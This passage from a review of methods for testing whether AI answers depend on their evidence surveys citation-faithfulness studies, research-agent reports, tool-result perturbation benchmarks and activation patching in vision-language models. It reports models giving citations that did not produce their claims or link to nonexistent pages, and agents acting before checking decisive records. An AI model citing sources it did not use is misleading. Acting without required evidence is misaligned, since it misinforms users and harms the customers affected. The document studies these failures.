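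Neither label shows what produced the original answer. A model that repeats the true number may have first read it in the passage and relied on memory only when the edited passage looked wrong. It's also possible that a model that gives the false number first answered from memory, then switched to the passage's number only when the two disagreed. The second case is plausible because Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, yet followed the edited passages on 191 of them. The test does establish that those 191 answers depend on the passages, which is what someone relying on the system most needs to know.

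It also doesn't identify which passage the model used, because the researchers changed every passage in the same way. A tester could instead give each passage a different false date, then use the date in the answer to identify the passage the model used and check whether the model cited it. However, contradictions between the passages may change how the model chooses among them.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether a standard support check could identify the parametric claims. It did no better than chance, even when it looked only at the cited passage. The passages contradicted every parametric claim, so this result shows that the classifiers were poor at noticing a changed number. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 parametric claims and for 96.5% of the cited contextual ones, so a simple search for the number would have separated them almost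 perfectly. Abbas and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That can't explain the failure here, but it is a good reason to expect support checks to fail in ordinary use, where the passages contain the true number and support the claim whatever its source.

Deleting text didn't identify the source either. ContextCite's scores, which come from deleting random sets of sentences, separated the two groups of claims no better than chance. Deleting a passage removes support for a number but doesn't supply a different one, so a model that already knows the number can still produce it.

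### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal components that produce a citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated fact of the same form. They then used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another and records how the output changes. Their measure was the decision margin $m$ between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one:

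$$\text{Score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{unrelated}}}{m_{\text{relevant}} - m_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Patching activations from the relevant run into the unrelated one scores 1 if it fully restores the preference for a citation and 0 if it has no effect on it.

No single component controlled citing. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions have to hold together. One condition seems to be that a name in the question matches a name in the document. The question mentions Uganda in both runs, but the activations at that word differ depending on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Patching the activations at that word alone was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive.

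van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations without much effect on the answers. When they amplified the components that favoured citing by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers were almost as accurate as before.

Matching names would help explain why four planted words can attract a citation, although that result comes from a different model. However, the unrelated documents differed from the relevant ones in both the name and the fact. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have shown whether the name alone is enough. Most of the experiments also used a single document, so they test whether the model cites, not which of several passages it picks. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far answering and citing share components.

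### Reports by research agents

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Most studies of these reports test whether citations are present or whether the cited sources support the claims, not whether those sources caused the agent to make the claims.

The cited page may never have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The pooled rate was 10.7% for two research agents and 4.8% for eight models with simple web search, but the agents differed widely (13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's). Giving three models a link-checking tool reduced the share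 of dead links to below 1%. A working link shows only that the page exists, because the model may have added it after writing the sentence, to replace a dead one.

Unsupported claims are a bigger problem than broken links or irrelevant pages. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports and used another model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the support rate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the failures may come from the scoring, which applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit and colleagues,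 2025) reports a similar range for citation accuracy, 40% to 80%.

A correct result can come with a false citation. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that planned valid syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts.

In many of these systems, the model that writes the report hasn't read the pages it cites. It works from notes by other models, which may themselves work from summaries. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced unsupported sentences back through these stages in three open systems, whose citations supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed one. They classified each error by comparing a model's output with what that model had received:

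- Hallucination: nothing in the input supports the sentence.
- Uncited input: the sentence relies on material that arrived without a citation.
- Uncited output: the input had a citation, but the model dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the sentence cites only some of the sources it needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three, the model that assembles the report introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. When that model was given extracts from the pages instead of other models' notes, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors were about 4 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance.

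This method finds the note that supports a sentence, which may not be the note that produced it. The model could well have written the sentence from memory instead. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model correctly answered 36.65% of 3,869 test questions for search agents without searching. To test for causation, a tester could save all the pages and notes from one run, alter a fact in a cited page, and rerun only the stages that depend on that page. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet checks even the full chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

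A report can be unbalanced even if its citations are faithful, because an agent's early search results influence its later searches and so determine which documents it reads. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proves that measuring a search policy's effect on the evidence an agent reads requires intervening on the search.

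## Testing whether agents act on what their tools return

A vision-language model receives one X-ray and gives one answer, but an agent asked to refund a duplicate charge might look up the customer, then the charge, then the refund policy. Each result affects what it looks up next. If a tester changes the result of the second lookup, the agent might repeat that lookup, skip the third or ask the customer a question. From then on, the original and altered runs differ in evidence as well as actions.

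An altered tool result can affect the outcome by two routes. It stays in the agent's context, where it can influence every later decision, and it can change what the agent does, which changes what the tools return later. The total effect includes both, but a test may capture only one, depending on how much of the run the tester holds fixed.

### Three designs

| Design | What stays fixed | What it measures | Main weakness |
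|---|---|---|---|
| Score one decision | everything before the altered result | change in the probabilities of the next action | doesn't show how the task ends |
| Replay from the altered step | everything before the altered result, including the state of the tools | change in the outcome from that point on | needs an exact copy of the tools' state |
| Rerun the whole task | the task and its environment, apart from the altered result | change in the outcome of a complete run | runs can diverge before the agent reaches the alteration |

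The designs can give different results for the same agent. Suppose a tester changes a record from "duplicate" to "not a duplicate" for one lookup only. The agent looks up the record again, gets the true version and issues the refund. Scoring the next decision shows a large effect, because the agent chose a second lookup over a refund, but a replay shows no effect on the outcome. If the agent never opens the record in a full rerun, the alteration has no effect there either. Full reruns also need a baseline of unaltered reruns, since chance differences build up over many steps.

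Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested single decisions by Qwen3-8B as a customer service agent for a simulated shop. They kept the rest of the conversation fixed and replaced the result of one order lookup with an error message, a record with a false order status, or a record with a payment method that didn't belong to the customer. They then calculated the probability of each possible next action, either using one of 16 tools or replying to the customer.

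After the error message, the model became more likely to look up the current data again in 34 of 53 cases and less likely in two. In the decisions after the false status, its preferred action changed 15 times, nine times to a tool that modifies data but never to a lookup. Some of these changes may have been appropriate for the order as described, because the status determines what the shop's policy allows.

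The false payment method never changed the model's preferred action. But the scores measure only which tool the model would use, so they would not show whether it would charge the wrong card.

To follow the effect further, Xu and colleagues made the model continue through a fixed list of actions. This isolates the effect of the altered context, because the agent can't respond by choosing different actions. But the fixed actions soon depart from what the agent would have done. Two steps after the lookup, the prescribed action was no longer the model's first choice in a third to a half of cases, even when nothing had been altered.

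A replay lets the agent react. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used replays to estimate how much a single search or read contributed to an answer. They restored the tools to their state just before the decision, ran the agent's chosen action and an alternative, and let the same agent finish both branches. If $Y^+$ and $Y^-$ are 1 when the chosen and alternative branches end with the right answer and complete supporting evidence, and 0 otherwise, then

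$$D = Y^+ - Y^-$$

One pair of branches gives a noisy measurement, but the average over many pairs gives the value of the decision relative to the alternatives. A tester could apply the same procedure to evidence by keeping the action fixed and changing what the tool returns.

The restored state has to include details that the agent can't see, such as the tools' internal counters and the version of the search index. Live services and irreversible actions make restoring the state harder. A tester can't unsend an email, for example, and so needs an isolated copy or a simulation of the service.

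### Withholding a decisive record

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) reran complete tasks. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, healthcare operations and smart-home control. Software checks whether an agent obtained the required evidence before changing anything. For example, looking up charge C1 doesn't justify refunding charge C2, even if the amounts are the same.

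Agents often acted before finishing the required investigation. In tasks that called for a single action, they did so in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they acted. When agents finished investigating before they acted, nine of the ten configurations of model and harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) succeeded at least 93.2% of the time.

The researchers intervened on 43 of these single-action cases by making one decisive record unavailable. They tested three configurations and counted the runs in which the agent still acted.

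| Runs with an action | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record available | 41 of 42 | 36 of 43 | 42 of 43 |
| Record unavailable | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Record unavailable, agent receives the relevant tool results | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Record unavailable, requester vouches for it | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

Without the record, the probability of acting fell by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. The researchers ran each case only once without the record, so a change in any single case could be due to chance. The overall fall is unlikely to be, because DeepSeek and Qwen each acted in all but one case when they had the record.

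In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it used the affected tool at some point. The agent might have used the tool after acting or to look up something else, so this doesn't prove that it saw the gap and ignored it. Agents also used the tool more often when the record was missing. DeepSeek's average rose from 1.12 to 2.57 queries per case, which suggests that the gap influenced its search even in some runs where it went on to act.

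For 22 of the cases, Lin and colleagues also made a version in which the record was present but contradicted a condition for acting. The probability of acting fell by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points. This fall is larger than the one for missing records, but it comes from a different set of cases, so it doesn't show that contradictions have more effect. When the researchers compared the two interventions on the same cases in another harness, DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 cases under each, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 under one and 6 of 22 under the other.

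Surprisingly, all three configurations acted much less often when the requester told the agent that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a conflicting claim than to missing evidence alone. Alternatively, the claim may have drawn agents' attention to the record, making them more likely to notice that it was missing. A control message that mentioned the record without vouching for it would help to separate these explanations. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

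Lin and colleagues say that their analysis captures "observable support rather than internal reliance". Their software can establish that a record was available to the agent before it acted, but not that the agent used it. The interventions also show that the record's availability affected behaviour. But withholding a record, like removing an image, doesn't show what produced any particular action.

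### When the tool's result is false

Other researchers change a tool's result to something false and count how often the agent repeats it. In ToxicBench, the benchmark in *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), agents answer questions about small, made-up data tables. Software runs the agent's query correctly, then alters the result before the agent receives it. In one example, Store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the agent receives that amount with Store A's name. The table is unchanged, so the agent can find the error by looking at the rows.

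In three agent frameworks, a GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks fell from 92–99% when its tools returned correct results to 59–67% when they were set to return altered ones, a drop of 26 to 39 points. This probably understates the effect of receiving a false result, because in 14% to 26% of the altered runs the agent never triggered the alteration.

These failures are evidence that the agent's answers depend on what its tools return. An agent that answers "Store A" because the tool returned "Store A" is behaving as a tester would hope. Its answer is wrong because the tool's result no longer depends on the table. An answer tracks the facts only if the tool's result depends on the facts and the answer depends on that result.

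Nor does a right answer after a false result show that the agent checked. The table compares three possible agents.

| Agent | Correct result | False result, table intact | False result, table changed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the result | Store B | Store A | Store A |
| Answers from memory | Store B | Store B | Store B |
| Checks the result against the table | Store B | Store B | Store A |

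Only the last agent responds to the data and is also protected against a faulty tool. If the tester alters only the tool's result, this agent looks the same as one that answers from memory, so the tester also has to change the table. ToxicBench uses made-up data, so its agents are unlikely to be answering from memory, but that possibility matters for questions about the real world.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on such questions. They used a language model to rewrite real search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. They also altered the output of an arithmetic program and the summaries another language model wrote for the agent. When the false content was plausible, agents repeated it in 68.0% of search runs, 35.5% of arithmetic runs and 40.1% of summary runs.

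Models adopted the false search result on 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without tools. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tools, but several switched to Albert II after a false search result. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rate was 33.3% to 40.0%.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. Search exists partly to correct outdated memories, and an agent that kept its old answer about who holds an office would often be wrong. Adopting the search result is harder to defend when the fact never changes or the result makes no sense. When the search results gave "11" or another unrelated value as the answer, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time. The large gap between 12.6% and 68.0% also shows that measured dependence varies with the plausibility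 of the altered value, as Abbas and colleagues found when they changed dates in retrieved passages.

Whether evidence comes from a tool or from the user can also affect how often models accept it. Six models adopted false arithmetic 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. For search results, the two rates were nearly equal (75.4% and 77.4%). The set-ups also differed in whether the model could use tools, so the source alone may not explain the whole gap in arithmetic. Testers should still deliver altered evidence through the channel the agent normally uses.

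Making an agent depend less on false results can also make it depend less on true ones. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with their own knowledge, adoption of false results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling models to verify conflicting results with more tool use lowered adoption only to 70.0%, but left accuracy unchanged. A reliability test should therefore measure both how often an agent adopts false results and how accurate it is with correct ones.

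### When checking helps

Whether a check helps depends on what it returns. Tao and Yin first altered only one tool result per run, and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of the 118 tasks. Running the model again and using its second answer raised success to 100%. The second run included no instruction to verify anything, but by then the tool was returning correct results. Asking the model to check its first answer gave 90%, and adding a checklist gave 97%.

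The automatic scorer marked some correct answers as wrong, so these figures don't show that checking is worse than starting again. When people graded 20 of the tasks, they accepted every answer from the version that checked, while the scorer accepted 80%.

A more controlled experiment varied what the agent received on its second attempt. With correct evidence, the agent succeeded in all 48 fresh attempts and in 47 of 48 reviews of its earlier work. With fully corrupted evidence, it never succeeded at either.

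The researchers also ran 1,572 trials in which later results could also be false. In 101 of them, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check returned corrupted evidence, so the agent may have followed its evidence throughout. In the other 23, a relevant check returned an unaltered result, but that result didn't necessarily contain enough information to correct the mistake.

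### Edits that should and shouldn't change the answer

Meng and colleagues tested whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent that they had trained with their replay method follows evidence. They made six kinds of edit, with 300 pairs of original and edited evidence for each. An agent that follows evidence should keep its answer after a paraphrase or an irrelevant addition, but change it when an edit deletes a fact or changes a relation, a value or the scope of a statement.

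The agent responded correctly to 92.21% of the paraphrases and averaged 69.36% across the four kinds of edit that changed the meaning. As with the two kinds of X-ray swap, neither figure is enough by itself.

The remaining 30.64% can include both cases where the agent ignored the edit and cases where it reacted but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, after reading that not all of six sensors had passed a test, the agent concluded that some had passed, although none may have. It handled 62.25% of such scope edits correctly.

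In one deletion test, one passage says that Mara Lin founded Cedar Museum and another that she was born in Bellhaven. After the researchers removed the birth passage, their agent replied that the evidence didn't give her birthplace. An agent trained by a comparison method still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the museum passage. Lin and the museum appear to be invented, so the agent probably didn't get the name from general knowledge. It might have seen the example in training or kept the name from an earlier step, and a tester would have to rule out both before attributing the answer to how it used the remaining passage.

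### Masking the region that a medical agent used

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, built an agent that estimates the probability of a finding on a chest X-ray. It can call a tool that scores the image and sometimes marks a region as evidence. In 77 cases where the agent had adopted the tool's evidence, the researchers masked the marked region and ran the agent again. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, worsened from 0.441 to 0.470. The researchers conclude from this that the region contributed causally to the agent's decisions.

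The evidence for this is weak. The paper doesn't report a matched test with a mask elsewhere on the X-ray, so the mask itself could account for the change. In a separate test of the tool, masking regions marked by experts lowered its score by 0.133, but random masks also lowered it by 0.084. The agent was already performing badly before the intervention, since answering "50%" every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. The tested version is also described as taking its evidence score from a non-visual source, so it is unclear how the masked region could have supplied that score.

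Masking the region that the tool had chosen had exactly zero effect on the tool's score. Huang and colleagues explain that the tool finds the next most suspicious region and returns nearly the same score. If so, the next region would serve as a backup, and masking only the first would be misleading. But random masks also had exactly zero effect in this comparison, although they did have an effect in the other one, so the measurement may instead be faulty. A tester could check for a backup by recording which region the tool chooses after each mask and masking that one too.

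### Replacing a step and running the rest again

When an agent fails, replacing one of its steps can help to find out where it went wrong. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do this as follows:

1. Record the failed run as a series of steps, such as pieces of reasoning and tool calls.
2. Ask a language model for three small corrections to one step.
3. Insert each correction, keep everything before it, and run the later steps again.
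4. Give the step a responsibility score of 1 if any correction makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise.
5. Repeat this for the other steps, and choose the smallest successful edit as the repair.

In symbols, if $s_i'^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th correction to step $s_i$ and $V$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the score is

$$CRS(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} V\big(\text{run with } s_i \text{ replaced by } s_i'^{(k)}\big)$$

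Across mathematics, programming and two web-browsing benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). For programming, the researchers ran the corrected code. For browsing, they had a language model predict whether the changed run would succeed instead of rerunning it. They then checked 30 repairs from each browsing benchmark by hand and confirmed 90.9% on one and 86.2% on the other.

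The repair prompts also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving out the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions on which the overall rate was 21.9%. Many of those repairs may therefore have worked by moving the run towards a known answer. On programming tasks, where success means the code passes its tests, leaving out the answer raised the rate by 6.4 points.

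A score of 1 shows that changing a step was enough to make the run succeed, but not that the step caused the failure, because a later correction can compensate for an earlier mistake. Taking the best of several attempts also makes a score of 1 more likely by chance. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding on any rerun, whatever the correction. If a tester tries three corrections at each of ten steps, the chance that at least one step scores 1 is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. Rerunning from the same steps without corrections would show how much of the repair rate comes from chance.

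Recording the steps can also cause failures. On the mathematics problems, the structured format initially lowered accuracy to 75.0%, from 88.1% with ordinary written reasoning, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

CausalFlow changes the agent's own reasoning and tool calls, so it tests which decisions mattered. To test whether the agent's actions depend on evidence, a tester would start from a successful run, replace a tool's result with one that warrants a different action, and check whether the agent takes that action.

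### Changing a robot's instruction

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. If a kitchen scene contains one mug and one obvious place to put it, the model can work out the task from the scene and ignore the instruction, much as a model can answer a question about an X-ray from the question's wording and ignore the image.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 moments from recorded robot demonstrations. They kept the images fixed and made five kinds of change to the instruction:

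- Replace a word with a synonym.
- Replace it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple".
- Reverse a direction, such as "left" to "right".
- Name an object that isn't in the scene.
- Delete the whole instruction.

They measured the effects inside the models with activation patching and a faster approximation to it. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but much less to rewording. A model should react little to a synonym, but it should react to the name of an absent object because the robot can't carry out that instruction. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the noun had little influence on which object the model acted on.

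The strong reaction to directions doesn't show that the models understood them. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the movement in the original demonstration. If the instruction changed from "left" to "right", a model that correctly turned right and one that moved at random would both depart from the demonstration. The demonstrations also cover only ten tasks, with simple instructions and scenes that may reveal what to do even without them.

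These tests measured single predictions, without the models controlling a robot. During a real task, each movement changes the next camera image, so a small effect of the instruction could grow or disappear. Wulff and Cangelosi cite earlier work by Grant and colleagues that found such models effectively vision-only after fine-tuning, because visual information alone restored nearly the same behaviour when the instruction was empty. The findings are compatible, since an instruction can affect a model's calculations without changing whether the robot completes the task.

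In a more decisive test, the tester would place two identical mugs in front of the robot and ask for the left one in some runs and the right one in others. The robot could no longer infer the task from the scene, and each instruction would require a different movement. The tester would also need to reword each instruction without changing its meaning and check that the robot still reached for the same mug.

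## Tracing dependence inside the model

A robot that reaches for whichever mug it is asked for depends on its instruction, but that behavior doesn't show how the instruction affected the movement. A tester who can read and overwrite the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on, can trace how it did. This can also reveal dependence that no test that changes only the input can detect, because a backup keeps the output the same.

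### Direct and indirect effects

A mediator is an intermediate state through which an input affects an output. Suppose one component of a model responds to fluid on an X-ray, but the X-ray can also affect the answer by routes that bypass this component. Let $m(x, c)$ be the decision margin in favour of "Yes" when the model receives film $x$ and the component is in the state that film $c$ would produce. An invented model has these margins:

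| Film | Component's state | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| clear | as for the clear film | −2 |
| fluid | as for the clear film | −1 |
| clear | as for the fluid film | 1 |
| fluid | as for the fluid film | 3 |

Write $x$ for the film with fluid and $x^*$ for the clear one. The total, direct and indirect effects, in Pearl's sense, are

$$TE = m(x,x) - m(x^*,x^*) = 3 - (-2) = 5$$

$$DE = m(x,x^*) - m(x^*,x^*) = -1 - (-2) = 1$$

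$$IE = m(x^*,x) - m(x^*,x^*) = 1 - (-2) = 3$$

The direct effect comes from changing the film while keeping the component as it was, and the indirect effect comes from changing the component while keeping the film as it was. The two effects add up to 4, not 5, because the component in this model has more influence when the rest of the network is also processing a film with fluid.

A clear film always puts the component in its "clear" state, so the two middle rows never occur in ordinary use and the tester has to create them.

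### Activation patching

Activation patching creates them in four steps:

1. Run the model on the film with fluid and store its activations. Researchers call this the clean run.
2. Run the model on an altered film, here one with clear lungs, and record the output.
3. Run the altered film again, but overwrite the activations at one place with the stored ones. Let all later layers compute as usual.
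4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the first run.

The place can be a whole layer, the positions of the image tokens, or a single attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) score the result as a share of the gap between the two runs, as van Dort and Heuss did for citations. They call this the restoration score.

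In the example, copying the component's state in the restoring direction, from the run on the fluid film into the run on the clear film, gives a score of $(1+2)/(3+2) = 0.6$. A tester can also disrupt the original answer by copying the "clear" state into the run on the fluid film, which gives $(-1-3)/(-2-3) = 0.8$.

The two directions can differ much more than this. If either of two components is enough to produce a "Yes", restoring one brings back the whole answer, but disrupting one has no effect. If both are necessary, disrupting either one removes the answer, and restoring only one has no effect. The citation heads in van Dort and Heuss's study were closer to the second pattern.

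### Noise or a second real image

The altered input can be random noise or another real image, and the choice affects what the test measures. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two in Qwen3-VL-4B. Information from an image can reach the answer by two routes. It can pass directly from the image tokens to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, or it can pass first to the question's tokens and from them to the last token.

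The researchers ran three tests on questions about which object a picture shows.

| Intervention | Result on drawn shapes | Result on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the question tokens' states from a run on a different real image | 100% of answers still fit the original image | 96.7% still fit it |
| Give the model noise, and copy the question tokens' states from a run on the real image | 100% correct | 81.9% correct |
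| Stop the last token from reading the image tokens | no change in accuracy | accuracy rises by 1.4 points |

When the two routes carry conflicting information, as in the first test, the answer follows the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally uses the direct route and can fall back on the other. A tester who ran only the second test might conclude that the model recognises objects through the question's tokens, and one who ran only the third might conclude that the direct route does nothing. Noise shows what a route can do when the other carries no competing information, while a second real image shows which route the answer follows when they disagree. Neither quite matches the ordinary case, in which both routes carry the same answer and might both contribute.

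The main route depends on the task. For questions about how two objects are arranged, 98.0% of answers on drawn shapes and 91.4% on photographs followed the question's tokens. For questions about the position of a single object, none did on drawn shapes, but 89.9% did on photographs. Even listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted some object recognition to the question's tokens, although rewording alone did not. A tester therefore can't identify the route for one question and assume it holds for all of them.

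### When the image and the prior disagree

A picture of a blue banana conflicts with a model's prior that bananas are yellow. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used 493 such pictures to find out why models sometimes answer according to the prior instead of the image. A model might fail to detect the blue, or it might detect it and still answer "yellow".

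They found that information about the color was present whether the model answered correctly or not. Simple classifiers could read it from the activations a tenth of the way through each of ten models, with an AUROC above 0.86, and did about as well when the model went on to answer wrongly. The distance between a model's activations for the blue and yellow versions was also similar for right and wrong answers, with the ratio of the two distances between 0.81 and 1.20. This is good evidence that the vision encoder wasn't the problem, but weaker evidence that the later layers could have used the information, because an outside classifier may pick up a pattern that the model never uses.

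The size of the margin in the final layer predicted success, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. But that margin nearly determines the answer, so the correlation explains little.

To test what the activations do, the researchers ran nine models on the odd-colored pictures and, at one layer, copied in activations from the normally colored versions.

| Activations copied | Answers that changed to the usual color |
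|---|---|
| all tokens | 60–84% |
| image tokens only | 51–84% |
| text tokens only | 0–2% |
| last token only | 0–1% |

Image tokens alone kept 70% of the full effect in Qwen2-VL, 81% in the smaller InternVL2 and 97% or more in the other seven models. The color was therefore still in the image tokens at that layer. The figure for text tokens comes from one kind of question, at one depth in each network, and Salazar and colleagues' results on spatial relations show why it shouldn't be generalised.

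Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the changed answers as flips from the image to the prior. The design can't establish this, because the copied activations came from a picture of a yellow banana. A model that answers "yellow" after the patch may be reporting the color in its new image tokens, which would also explain why none of the 900 patched answers flipped the other way. Copying from a green banana would separate the two explanations, since a model that reads the image tokens should answer "green".

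Lietzow and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the question. They showed five models an oddly colored strawberry and asked either what color it was in the picture or what color strawberries usually are. The models were 86% to 96% accurate when asked about the picture, or when the strawberry was red. When the strawberry was an odd color and the question asked for the usual one, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%. On these questions, the image often overrode what the models knew about strawberries.

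The researchers then looked for the attention heads that affect whether the model answers from the picture or from the prior, using only cases where the model had answered both questions correctly. Patching identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads. When they set the outputs of the heads that promoted the switch to zero, 68% to 96% of the answers based on the prior changed to the color in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers based on the picture changed to the usual color. They conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from the prior. The pattern also appeared with pictures of other unusual objects, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, though with only 17 to 33 examples per model.

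The heads may carry the instruction to give the usual color rather than the knowledge of what that color is. Because the image was the same in both runs, heads that read its color would behave similarly in both, so the search would tend to miss them. Lietzow and colleagues checked for such heads by varying the image and keeping the question fixed. Removing the heads they found this way changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the image-based answers, so in some models the contrast is less extreme than the main result suggests.

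The effect of patching a single head also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying a head's activations from a run about the picture into a run about the usual color flipped the answer away from the prior in 26.9% to 74.0% of cases. Copying in the opposite direction flipped the answer to the prior in at most 2.6% of cases, although the paper describes the heads as sufficient to restore answers from the prior.

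### When during an answer the image still matters

A model that writes several sentences before its answer could read the image at any point. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cut off this access partway through. Their method, attention knockout, stops chosen tokens from attending to the image tokens but keeps everything the model has already computed. The knockout loss is the resulting fall in accuracy.

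When Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave only a final answer, blocking the image while it answered didn't reduce accuracy, as long as the model could read the image while processing the question. When the model reasoned in writing first, blocking the image from the start of the answer did reduce accuracy. The instruction to reason didn't cause this drop by itself, since accuracy didn't fall when the researchers kept the instruction but forced an immediate answer.

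The researchers next chose when to block the image based on what the model had written. They showed it a picture of colored shapes and asked which quarter contained a particular object, such as the only red triangle. They then asked how many blue objects were in that quarter, which requires colors that the first answer never mentioned. Blocking the image just before the model wrote the first of these colors lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but accuracy did not change (0.0 points) when they blocked it after the text contained enough information to give the count.

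A loss of accuracy could come from the disruption rather than the missing content, so Osaka and colleagues also replaced the stored states of the image tokens with states from a recolored picture that had a different correct count. Swapping the states before the model wrote the colors moved its answers towards the new count, but swapping them afterwards had no observed effect. Recoloring an object in an irrelevant quarter lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

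The final answer still depended on the image, despite the zero loss. The model got the colors in its text from the image, so a different picture at the start would have led to different text and a different count. A late cut removes only the direct route from the image to the rest of the answer. By then, the model might have been relying on the colors it had written, on information already stored in the states of the text tokens, or on an answer it had already settled on. This experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

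However, the visible text can't fully explain how much the model depends on the image. The researchers replayed the same first 64 tokens twice, once with the image accessible while the model processed the question and once without. Both times, they then blocked the image for the rest of the answer. For text originally written with access to the image, the loss was 6 points when the image had been accessible during the question and 14 when it hadn't. The model's dependence on the image can therefore differ even when the words are identical, because the activations behind them differ.

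### How much one component carries

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* measures how much of an image's effect passes through each attention head. For each of 50 photographs, the researchers made a second version with one object erased and the gap filled in. They ran the model on the erased version, copied in one head's activations from the original, and calculated the mediation fraction

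$$MF = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}$$

$P$ is the perplexity of the right answer. It is 1 if the model gives that answer a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability falls. If perplexity is 5 without the object, 2 with it and 3.5 after the patch, the head's mediation fraction is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

Most heads scored close to zero. The few with high scores were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL-3.5. Naming an object and drawing a box around it relied on largely different heads, with at most two of the top ten in common. As a check, the researchers switched off high-scoring heads, which damaged localization much more than switching off the same number of low-scoring ones.

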